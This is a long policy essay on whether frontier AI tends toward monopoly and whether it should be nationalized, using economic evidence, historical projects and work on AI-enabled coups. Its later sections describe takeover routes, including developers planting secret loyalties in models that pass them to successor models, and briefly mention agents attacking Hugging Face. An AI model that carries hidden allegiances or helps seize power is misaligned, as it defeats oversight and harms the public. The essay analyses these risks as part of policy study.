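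Anthropic's margins suggest that frontier AI is not priced like a commodity. According to Tom's Hardware, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. In a commodity market, competition would have pushed prices much closer to that cost. Anthropic also made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Scarcity explains part of the margin, since the company reports that customers want more than its compute can supply. Competition may still be having some effect on prices. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

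A firm that builds applications on someone else's model can often switch to another model, and it can start without its own data centre. But model developers sell applications too. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and Anthropic sells a coding agent and an office assistant while supplying models to firms that make similar products. Nearly 12,000 organizations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and some of them presumably compete with it. For those competitors, a price rise or loss of access to the model is a greater threat than a monopoly in applications.

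### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Economies of scale can widen a leader's advantage. A developer pays for research and training once, so the cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it had 66 cents per dollar left to cover that compute. A rival with the same margin and compute bill but half the revenue would need 73 cents, so it would lose money even before paying its researchers. The larger company can spend its surplus on more compute and a better model, which brings in more customers.

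Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a scenario, summarized by ClawdBytes (2026), in which OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in under three years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If each held 40 per cent, the HHI would be at least 3,200. The assumed growth rates are not far from recent ones, since Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But DeepMind and Meta are also well funded and want the same chips, so an 80 per cent share for two companies looks like an extreme case.

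So far, scale has not kept the leading developer ahead. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was only $386 million, and at the end of 2025 it was using about a third less compute than OpenAI. Six months later, its model took the lead by just one point.

Automated AI research could be a more powerful advantage. A developer whose models do much of its research can use its best model, perhaps before releasing it, to build the next one sooner. At the present rate of 14 ECI points a year, a seven-week lead amounts to about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to about 19 points, more than double the present gap between closed and open-weight models. The follower would still be seven weeks behind, but its product would be much worse, and the leader could use its advantage to win the customers and compute that the follower needed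 to catch up.

The first company to automate AI research might not gain a monopoly. Followers can automate their own research, and they can learn from the leader's published work, its former employees and its models' answers. Research also requires experiments, which take compute no matter how capable the researcher is. The argument for a private monopoly holds only if automation produces gains faster than knowledge leaks out and the leader has enough chips to exploit them.

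There is evidence that the automation of AI research has begun, but little evidence that it is helping leading companies stay ahead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. It also found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. These figures show more use and more output at one company, but they do not measure how much faster its models improve. Epoch describes the frontier's progress since September 2024 as linear, whereas progress should eventually accelerate if AI is speeding up its own development.

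### What would make it a monopoly?

Frontier AI is an oligopoly with a frequently changing leader. It depends on a similarly small group of chip and cloud companies, some of which own parts of the developers they supply. The developers compete hard enough to limit one another's prices and to hurt any company that falls behind. But competition gives them little reason to correct a fault they all share, such as haste. It also does not show how politically dangerous a dominant developer would be.

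This assessment would change if one developer led the index for a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, by a margin too large for statistical error to explain. It would also change if open-weight models lagged by years instead of months, if one developer used more than half of frontier compute, which alone would add at least 2,500 points to the HHI, or if a cloud company gained control of a developer it had invested in. The hardest change to detect would be a growing gap between the models a company sells and those it keeps for its own researchers, because Epoch can score only models with published or testable results.

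## Would a government project build AI worse than competing companies?

The usual economic objection to nationalization is that a government project would build worse AI than the companies do, and more slowly. Two free-market writers made this case in 2026. In March, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nationalization would hand America's technological lead to its competitors, according to *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of his essay. In June, Adam Thierer reached much the same conclusion in an essay for the R Street Institute, based partly on the history of American regulation.

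### How a takeover could slow AI down

Nobody knows in advance which training method, product or company will succeed. In a market, people find out by trying many of them, and Thierer thinks this discovery process is the main thing nationalization would destroy. He points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. An official choosing which developers to fund in 2020 could not have picked Anthropic, because it did not exist yet. A government that owned the industry would have to choose companies and technical approaches itself, and without competitors it would be slow to notice a bad choice.

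Politicians also want things from a company other than good products. Thierer's example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute expects legislators to fight to bring public data centres to their districts, or to keep them out, and says later administrations could insist on union labour or American-made equipment. Voters may support these demands, but meeting them would add cost and delay.

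Cowen's main concern is talent. The best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and he thinks governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. Nighohossian cites Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, which failed at its launch after years of preparation. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI and argues that higher pay would not overcome it. Some engineers also have moral objections to military work. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* mentions a letter from 100 OpenAI and 856 Google employees, who urged their employers not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, but a government project that permitted either use could expect to lose some of these people.

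A government project might also lose private investment. Investors finance data centres because they expect AI to be sold worldwide. In a passage from June quoted by Willison (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that a new model earns good margins only until competitors catch up, so every week of official delay reduces the income available to pay for the model. He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies a government might approve. Ball was writing about limits on release. Under full public ownership, taxpayers would have to provide the capital.

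Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates how much a government project could spend. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now. NASA took about 0.8 per cent at the height of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Three years of spending at the higher rate could pay for a training run with around 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly two years earlier than on the current trend. But $122 billion a year is not much more than Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost, so a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would buy little more compute than those deals provide to one leading developer. A government project would compare better if private investors pulled back, as Schneier and Sanders think they may.

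The last step in the argument is that a rival, presumably China, would overtake a country whose AI industry had slowed down. The slower country could lose customers even before then. The Cairo Review suggests that when Washington can delay or restrict American models, foreign buyers have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight ones.

### The bomb, the Moon and synthetic fuel

Cowen concedes that the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb through top-down control. President Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, and the first test came 31 months later, in July 1945. The workforce peaked at 130,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148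 million. Few private investors would have tolerated that overrun, but in 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what they were paying for.

The Manhattan Project's managers were unsure which fuel they could produce, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State at the same time. With enough money, a state project can buy some of the variety that a market supplies. The bomb project also employed many people outside the government. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it operated like a large construction company, awarding contracts, hiring subcontractors and paying for research at universities from Columbia to Berkeley. An AI project organized this way, as Aschenbrenner's joint venture would be, could let its contractors pay company salaries, which would answer part of Cowen's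 point about talent. But contractors did so much of the work on the bomb that it is a poor test of public against private management.

Money and urgency do not guarantee that a government project will succeed. Stine compares the Manhattan Project with two later efforts, the Apollo programme and the energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 fiscal years, and put Americans on the Moon eight years after Congress decided to fund it. Energy research received $118 billion over 35 years and is generally considered less successful. It received less each year, an average of $3 billion against Apollo's $7 billion, but Stine also stresses differences in the goal and the customer. The bomb and the Moon landing were definite objectives, and the government was the main user of the technology. Energy research had to diversify supply, protect the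 environment and produce something people would buy, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, created in 1980 to support plants that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell.

AI resembles both kinds of project. A model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks has a definite purpose and one customer. A general assistant for a billion people is closer to energy or electricity. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* uses electricity as a counterexample to Aschenbrenner's argument. Armies depend on electricity, yet private companies developed and spread it, and no government thought it needed a Manhattan Project. Superintelligence would also be an awkward target for a crash programme because, unlike a bomb, it has no agreed test.

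The federal government already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but it has a different job from OpenAI or Anthropic, so even if it succeeded it would not show whether the government could do theirs. Launched in November 2025, it is meant to combine the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for research. According to the order that created it, its urgency and ambition are comparable to the Manhattan Project's. An article from the Alexander Hamilton Society objects that it has no means of coordinating industry or of bringing in private companies' ability to scale up.

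### What happened once the goal was met

After the war the project's workforce shrank while Congress argued about what should replace it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, and created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to take over the project's research. Civilian electricity became a major focus of the AEC's research, according to the Congressional Research Service. The monopoly lasted until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licence. In 1974 Congress split the AEC's work between an energy research agency and a nuclear regulator.

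James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform presents the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a warning in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill. He says the AEC put weapons ahead of electricity, lied about its bomb tests, and discredited nuclear power with its environmental record. The first charge is the most relevant to AI, since a public laboratory that served both the Pentagon and the public might put the Pentagon first. But Erwin goes too far when he claims that different priorities could have made electricity nearly free. Utilities were allowed to build reactors for most of the AEC's existence, and nuclear power never came close to that price.

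Erwin's other main example is ARPANET, the precursor to the internet. The Defense Department began developing it in 1966 and restricted membership to organizations with defence contracts, so outsiders built their own networks. A common protocol linked the separate networks on 1 January 1983, and Erwin concludes that government control delayed the internet by as much as 17 years. That figure counts all the time it took to invent and build the network as delay, and the Defense Department had also paid for the work that produced the protocol. The restriction on membership is a better criticism of government control, because in this case the state was good at starting a technology that had no obvious market but worse at letting people use it.

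Thierer's strongest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn had explained in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance needs the existing companies to deliver the service, so it gradually comes to treat their interests as the public's. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the CAB in the late 1970s. Kahn decided that regulatory capture there could not be fixed and worked to abolish the agency. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

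But the airlines were private companies throughout this period, so the CAB is evidence about soft nationalization, especially licensing, more than about public ownership. An agency that approved each frontier model would depend on a few developers for information and for the services the government used, and it might well come to see a new competitor as a nuisance. A centralized project would have no domestic competitors to keep out, although its contractors would have a strong incentive to lobby for its budget.

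### Do private firms perform better?

Economists have much more systematic evidence about ordinary companies. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveyed studies of privatization, including one of the 500 largest industrial firms outside the United States in 1983, and found that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Another study in the survey followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983. It estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership would add 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run, which after ten years would make an airline 17 to 22 per cent more productive than under state ownership. The effect in the first few years was unclear, which matters for AI because the lead changes so often.

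This is partly because state firms have several goals, which can change with each administration. Governments also rarely let a large state firm go bankrupt, so its managers can survive losses that would put a private company out of business. A government can change some of this without selling the firms. In January 1990 Poland freed prices, opened many industries to foreign competition and signalled that it would not rescue failing firms. Most of its state-owned manufacturers improved markedly over the next three years.

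A more direct test comes from the Second World War, when the US government took over German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 companies in the United States. It held between 35 and 100 per cent of their shares for up to 23 years. Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin found no significant difference between the performance of these companies and that of private firms. However, they had suitable comparisons for only five of the 17, and the government was an unusual owner because it behaved as a passive investor and eventually sold every company. Kole and Mulherin think the companies operated efficiently because they faced competition throughout. If they are right, nationalizing one AI company and leaving its competitors alone would be much less harmful than merging all of them into one project. The effect of a partial stake is less clear. The study of the 500 firms found that companies with mixed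 ownership were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones, while later research in Canada found that they did better than state firms but much worse than private ones.

These results apply only partly to frontier AI. The survey covers enterprises that earn most of their income by selling goods and services, and profits are a poor measure of how well an organization makes discoveries. Governments also tend to own firms in industries where markets work badly, so a fair comparison is difficult. The theoretical economic case for private ownership is weaker when a product can harm people who neither make nor buy it, and the possibility of such harm is a large part of the dispute over AI. A follow-up survey by Megginson, Netter and Chahyadi (2005), in *Size and Impact of Privatisation*, still called privatization a very effective way to improve state-owned enterprises, but a laboratory trying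 to build superintelligence would have little in common with most of those enterprises.

Polar exploration may be a closer match. Jonathan Karpoff compared 35 government-funded and 57 privately funded expeditions to the Arctic between 1818 and 1909. As in frontier research, nobody knew the route, the work was dangerous and much of the glory went to whoever arrived first. Private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while government expeditions suffered most of the lost ships and deaths. The difference remained after Karpoff accounted for each expedition's aims, country, decade and leader's experience. Greater risk-taking by government crews would not explain it, because that should also have led to more discoveries. Karpoff attributes the difference to private organizers' better incentives. His findings cast some doubt on the assumption that a government project would be safer,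 though an expedition needed only a ship and a crew, and its failures killed nobody outside it.

### Why China leaves its labs private

China's government could take over a leading AI lab much more easily than Washington could, but it hasn't done so. Cowen observes that even in China, private companies built the strongest models. Beijing's "state steering" includes a good deal of help for these companies, according to The Cairo Review. The government has instructed state-owned enterprises to invest in compute, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of compute and evaluation of models. Official documents also promise better pay and easier movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and a 2025 law reaffirmed private firms' place in the economy. A takeover could drive away engineers, and even privileged access to state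 compute might not make up for their loss, according to the article.

Beijing's restraint in not seizing its AI labs supports the argument about talent, because the Chinese state has no ideological objection to public ownership. It is weaker evidence about performance, since Beijing has little need to seize labs it can already steer. The American lead doesn't settle whether private labs perform better either, because American restrictions on chip exports would hold Chinese labs back whoever owned them. The article warns that too much steering could undermine talent and experimentation. It also predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance or a crisis broke out over Taiwan, probably starting with stricter licensing and more party supervision.

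Even so, China's arrangement avoids several of the objections to a government project. The state provides some of the compute, which is the most expensive input, and competing companies decide how to use it. An American government that wanted more influence could do the same, since it could own data centres without employing the researchers. Officials would still have to decide which companies got the compute, and Thierer would expect companies to lobby over those decisions.

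### Is slower always worse?

The performance argument depends on the assumption that faster progress is better. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. A slow public project might be an improvement for someone who shares his alarm, but it would be a disaster for Aschenbrenner, who wants the government to stay ahead of China. Advocates of government control cannot easily promise that it would both win the race and calm it.

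How much a delay would harm a country depends on what AI turns out to do. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, rejects the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest and treats it as a possible source of broad economic growth. If that is right, a country whose best model is six months old can still gain most of the benefit by using it well. The same delay would do far more harm if, as Aschenbrenner assumes, AI will soon decide wars. The AI Now Institute disputes that protecting national champions makes a country more competitive. It was criticizing AI companies that seek public support, but a state monopoly would also be a national champion.

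Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than any administration, but that a government with no say would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants continuing government interference that helps somewhat with safety and gives officials some control, but not too much. He thinks the United States had such a system until early 2026. Companies kept national-security officials informed about their progress and tried to release relatively safe products, because they knew that an alarming one could bring formal regulation. Cowen preferred this to legislation because a law passed in 2024 would have taken little account of AI agents, which had become the main concern two years later.

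He claimed only that the system had worked relatively well and without major catastrophes, and he admitted it could not last forever. Four months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the threat of regulation had not been enough to make a leading developer contain its tests.

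## Is power safer with one government project or several companies?

A government project that built AI quickly and safely could still be dangerous, because the people in charge might use the AI to take over the country. The heads of a private company might try the same thing. Which arrangement is safer depends on who could stop such an attempt and whether AI would leave them any power to do so.

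### Rulers have needed people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. Even a refusal that fails to stop an order can help by warning everyone else. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations alarmed Congress and the public, and Nixon left office within a year.

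The Nixon case is one of several examples in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him, he would no longer have to persuade or frighten anyone into cooperating. He could break a strike by automating the strikers' jobs, and later replace his own allies too. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

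The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. AI was far less capable than this when the report appeared. It has perhaps come closest in hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

A coup using AI would not require a fully automated army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups like these succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or inertia. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with AI would not need to control every military machine if he could keep most of them from intervening.

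Engineers could try to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A system that did so reliably might be a stronger check than a soldier, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But an AI system usually has less information about its situation than a human does, so a commander could deceive it with false reports of an emergency. He could also use other AI systems to search for a legal argument that would get the machines to comply but that no human officer would take seriously. Armed forces may not want weapons that can refuse orders on legal grounds. Whoever decides which orders the machines refuse would also gain much of the power that thousands of soldiers used to hold.

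### Who could seize power, and how?

Forethought's coup report describes several routes to power, and they favour different people.

| Route | How it would work | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Military or government AI obeys one leader even when his orders are illegal | Heads of state and senior officers |
| Secret loyalty | A developer hides an allegiance in a model, which passes it on to the models it helps to build | Company executives, or the director of a government project |
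| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking AI than anyone else takes over or disables automated weapons | Anyone with exclusive access to that AI |
| Private force | AI designs weapons and robots build them before others can react | Heads of state through procurement, executives through control of industry |
| Conventional takeover | AI helps with propaganda, surveillance, lawsuits and the use of emergency powers | Heads of state and senior officers |

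AI that is openly loyal to a head of state is dangerous partly because the leader can ask for it without seeming to plot anything. Heads of state often formally command the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to want military AI to follow their orders. In one of the report's scenarios, developers train robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. The army deploys the robots anyway because international tension makes everyone hurry.

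An executive would more likely work in secret. He could tell automated AI researchers that already obey him to make the next model loyal to him. That model would help design its successors, one of which might eventually control military drones. In 2025 this would have taken so much skilled work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but a company that automated its research would have fewer employees who could notice. Auditors might still detect a hidden loyalty by searching a model's training data or testing its behaviour in many situations. They would struggle if their own AI was much weaker than the developer's, or if the developer kept the data from them.

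The private-force route is more speculative. The report estimates that an AI project in 2030 might command the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers, ignoring differences in skill. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development, so the estimate ranges from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times its size, and the risk depends heavily on where in that range the true number falls. Davidson and his co-authors think it would be very risky for an executive to try to build an army in secret. They find it more plausible that he would openly acquire a vast base of factories and robots, then convert it to weapons if the government tried to break up his company. Antitrust cases often take years, which might be too slow to prevent this.

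Heads of state have the advantage on most of these routes, because they start with lawful authority over the army and the police. They also have more recent examples to follow, since elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland weakened the checks on their power without AI. Davidson calls the AI version "autocratisation" in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*.

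Nationalization would give a head of state a company executive's routes to power in addition to his own. A president who wanted a secretly loyal model from a private company would need its executives to cooperate, and they might refuse or tell someone. If the government owned the company, he could appoint a director who would agree. The director might not be loyal to the president, either. In the report's longest scenario, the United States puts all frontier development into a government programme, Project Prometheus. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers, makes every later system secretly loyal to himself and surrounds the White House with combat robots. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that under public ownership someone would still have to run the laboratory and would face the temptations that come with the job.

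### States that become too strong or too weak

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a narrow corridor where state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score countries on the strength of state and society. Britain and the United States are Shackled Leviathans, which society holds in check. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 are Despotic Leviathans, states too strong for society to restrain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an Absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern. The model's scores are not much use as measurements, but it is interesting that the United States leans further toward the state than Britain does.

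*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) applies the same idea to advanced AI, which might push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government with an obedient AI workforce could watch and police its citizens in ways that used to take too many people. If the government lacked such a workforce, private owners of AI might have more money, expertise and force than it did.

The state could become weak without a coup. Forethought's coup report mentions, but does not explore, the possibility that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow the rest of the economy. If the company reinvested its profits and grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it could own most of the economy without breaking a law. Elected officials would keep their titles but depend on the company for most of what they did.

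Nationalizing the company would reduce this danger but make the other one worse. A government could instead hire enough technical staff to understand and inspect the companies, which would strengthen the state without giving it the laboratories. Neither measure would do much to maintain society's strength relative to the state. That strength has come largely from people whose work the state and employers needed, and AI could reduce that need whoever owned it.

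### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares the two arrangements directly and acknowledges how little anyone knows about the question. Its strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralizing AI development would be good. A much more tentative conclusion is that centralization would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

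A centralized project would concentrate power partly by removing rivals with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to share what it built. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to competitors, but a monopolist can keep the model for itself, which would leave everyone else weaker. The government would also be more closely involved. Any AI developer is likely to work with Washington, but a president can supervise one project more closely than ten.

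The government could design the project to limit these effects, for instance by letting private firms adapt its models and sell access to them. According to the note, however, the people in charge can reverse such policies. Competing companies have to sell their products to survive, while a monopolist that promised to share could break its promise once it was powerful enough not to need anyone's approval.

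Centralization would reduce racing, because a lone Western project could not lose to a Western competitor. Forethought thinks the gain might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies examine one another's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products when customers can tell the difference. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that these incentives are weak.

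Security is harder to judge. One project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and probably the government's best defences. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack earlier and try harder. A very large project could be more exposed than several small ones, since each additional building and employee gives an attacker another way in. Forethought expects that government help or security rules could protect several companies well enough, but says its researchers are not security experts. If only one site could be protected from attack by a state, the argument for a single project would be much stronger.

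The answer also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many others put it higher. Critics of the note have argued that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of building a misaligned system. Some also expect centralization to slow progress a great deal, which they regard as a benefit. A reader who fears misaligned AI much more than a dictator could accept most of the comparison and still prefer one project.

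Others think the argument is pointless because the industry will end up with one developer anyway. Forethought disagrees. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. The government could also choose soft nationalization.

### A worked example

The case for several projects assumes that they would restrain one another, but each additional project is also another group that might try to seize power. A simple calculation shows how much restraint would be needed to offset that added risk. Its figures are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

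Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. A lone project has no equal to stop it, so suppose its attempt would succeed 80 per cent of the time. The total risk is then 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 per cent.

Now suppose four independent projects each have the same 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent, almost four times the chance with a single project. But the other three projects have comparable AI and can expose or resist the plotter, so suppose only 15 per cent of attempts succeed. Each project then has a 0.75 per cent chance of seizing power, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9925⁴, or about 3 per cent.

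| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Four projects, strong resistance | 18.5% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Four projects, near break-even | 18.5% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Four projects, weak resistance | 18.5% | 40% | 7.8% |

The two arrangements are equally safe when the chance of success with four projects is near 20 per cent, a quarter of the single project's 80 per cent. Having several projects is safer only if rivals reduce the chance of success by a factor greater than roughly the number of projects. The 5 per cent figure hardly affects this result because it applies to both arrangements.

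The same rule makes it doubtful that more projects are always safer. For ten to be safer, a plot's chance of success would have to fall below about 8 per cent. The first rival probably matters most, because it gives auditors and the armed forces a second source of capable AI. A tenth project would add another possible plotter but little extra protection.

Rivals also have to be close behind to stop the leader. Leads in frontier AI have usually lasted only weeks, but a short lead might matter more once AI can do AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. If so, a rival four months behind would trail by about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and might be no more able to stop the leader than an ordinary company.

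The example has so far assumed that the projects are independent, but real ones would not be. They might buy the same chips, train on one another's output and copy the same security methods, so one hidden flaw could disable all of them. Suppose that in such a shared failure, rivals offer no resistance and each attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The risk with four projects would then be about 15 per cent if the failure occurred and 3 per cent if it did not. If the chance of a shared failure were above about one in twelve, the overall risk with four projects would be higher than with one.

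Collusion would have the same effect. Companies that expected a share of the power might help a plotter, or at least stand aside. If four companies always did so, they would be nearly four times as dangerous as one. If they planned everything together, they would in effect be a single project with a 5 per cent chance of trying, and the risk would return to 4 per cent. Shared investors and suppliers would make such coordination easier, though a coup would require much more than shared ownership.

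Having several projects could also change how likely each one is to try to seize power. Leaders may consider it only when they see a clear opportunity, and strong rivals would make such opportunities rarer. If rivals halved each project's chance of trying, four projects would be as risky as one when each attempt had about a 40 per cent chance of success, double the earlier figure. But rivals could also make an attempt more likely, if a company feared that a competitor was about to seize power and decided to act first.

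This calculation does not apply to a coup by a head of state, because a country with four AI companies has more executives than a country with one but still has only one president. Having several suppliers increases the number of people who can refuse to help him, but not the number of presidents who might attempt a coup. Since heads of state have the most routes to power, this favours several companies over a government project. The advantage disappears if the president can force all the suppliers to obey him at once, so the companies must be independent of the government as well as of one another.

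### How rivals abroad might respond

Centralization would also change how other countries act. Forethought's best guess is that it would intensify the race, though this is not obvious. Combining all American compute might produce a larger lead over China, which would give the United States room to slow down for safety. But China might combine its own laboratories in response, perhaps faster than the United States could, and might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause at the critical moment.

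Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They start from Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If both are true, China and Russia would have to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and would have good reason to stop it before it succeeded.

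Rival states might steal the model, which would erase the American lead. If the project was too secure to steal from, they might attack it. They could strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's sealed facilities would protect the project from spies but make it easier to destroy. In one war game about a race to transformative AI, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

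Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but the size of its buildings and its demand for electricity make that unlikely. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Even a successful project would give a few people a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. If capabilities leapt ahead fast enough, the first project to build AGI could even become a de facto world government, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*.

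The weak point is the assumption of a sudden, decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman adopt only for the sake of argument. If AI improves gradually, other countries will have time to respond, and the reasons for both the race and the pre-emptive attack become weaker. Their argument is strongest against someone who already accepts Aschenbrenner's premises. Even a limited attack on the United States would also be very risky for China, which might prefer to keep spying and hope to catch up. But smaller conflicts could still become more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turned into a war.

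Katzke and Futerman think that governments could avoid the race because it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their table of payoffs, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their description, a country that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above about 11 per cent, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

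That result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at 2. A government that valued it at 10 or more would race however much it trusted its rival, and some American advocates of AI supremacy do seem to value victory very highly. Katzke and Futerman's own example is less encouraging. In it, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 per cent. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

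If China believed that superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would have little reason to care whether OpenAI or the Pentagon was building it. A government project would still be more provocative, because its national purpose would be explicit, it could not be explained as commercial work, and more of the work would be in one place. But it might also make a treaty restricting superintelligence easier to keep. Inspectors could tell a dedicated superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI more easily than they could judge what several companies were doing in data centres that also serve paying customers. And if the US government ran the only American project, it could promise to stop it without first needing the power to stop every private company.

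## Could heavy regulation leave the government as the only user of superintelligence?

A government could become the only user of superintelligence without launching a project or buying a company. Some critics of AI regulation fear that safety rules would have this effect by restricting everyone except the state. In full, their argument has five steps:

1. The government restricts the training or release of powerful models to prevent a disaster.
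2. Smaller developers cannot afford to comply, so they leave.
3. The public loses access to the full capability of the best models.
4. The government exempts itself from the rules, usually in the name of national security.
5. The state alone uses what nobody else may.

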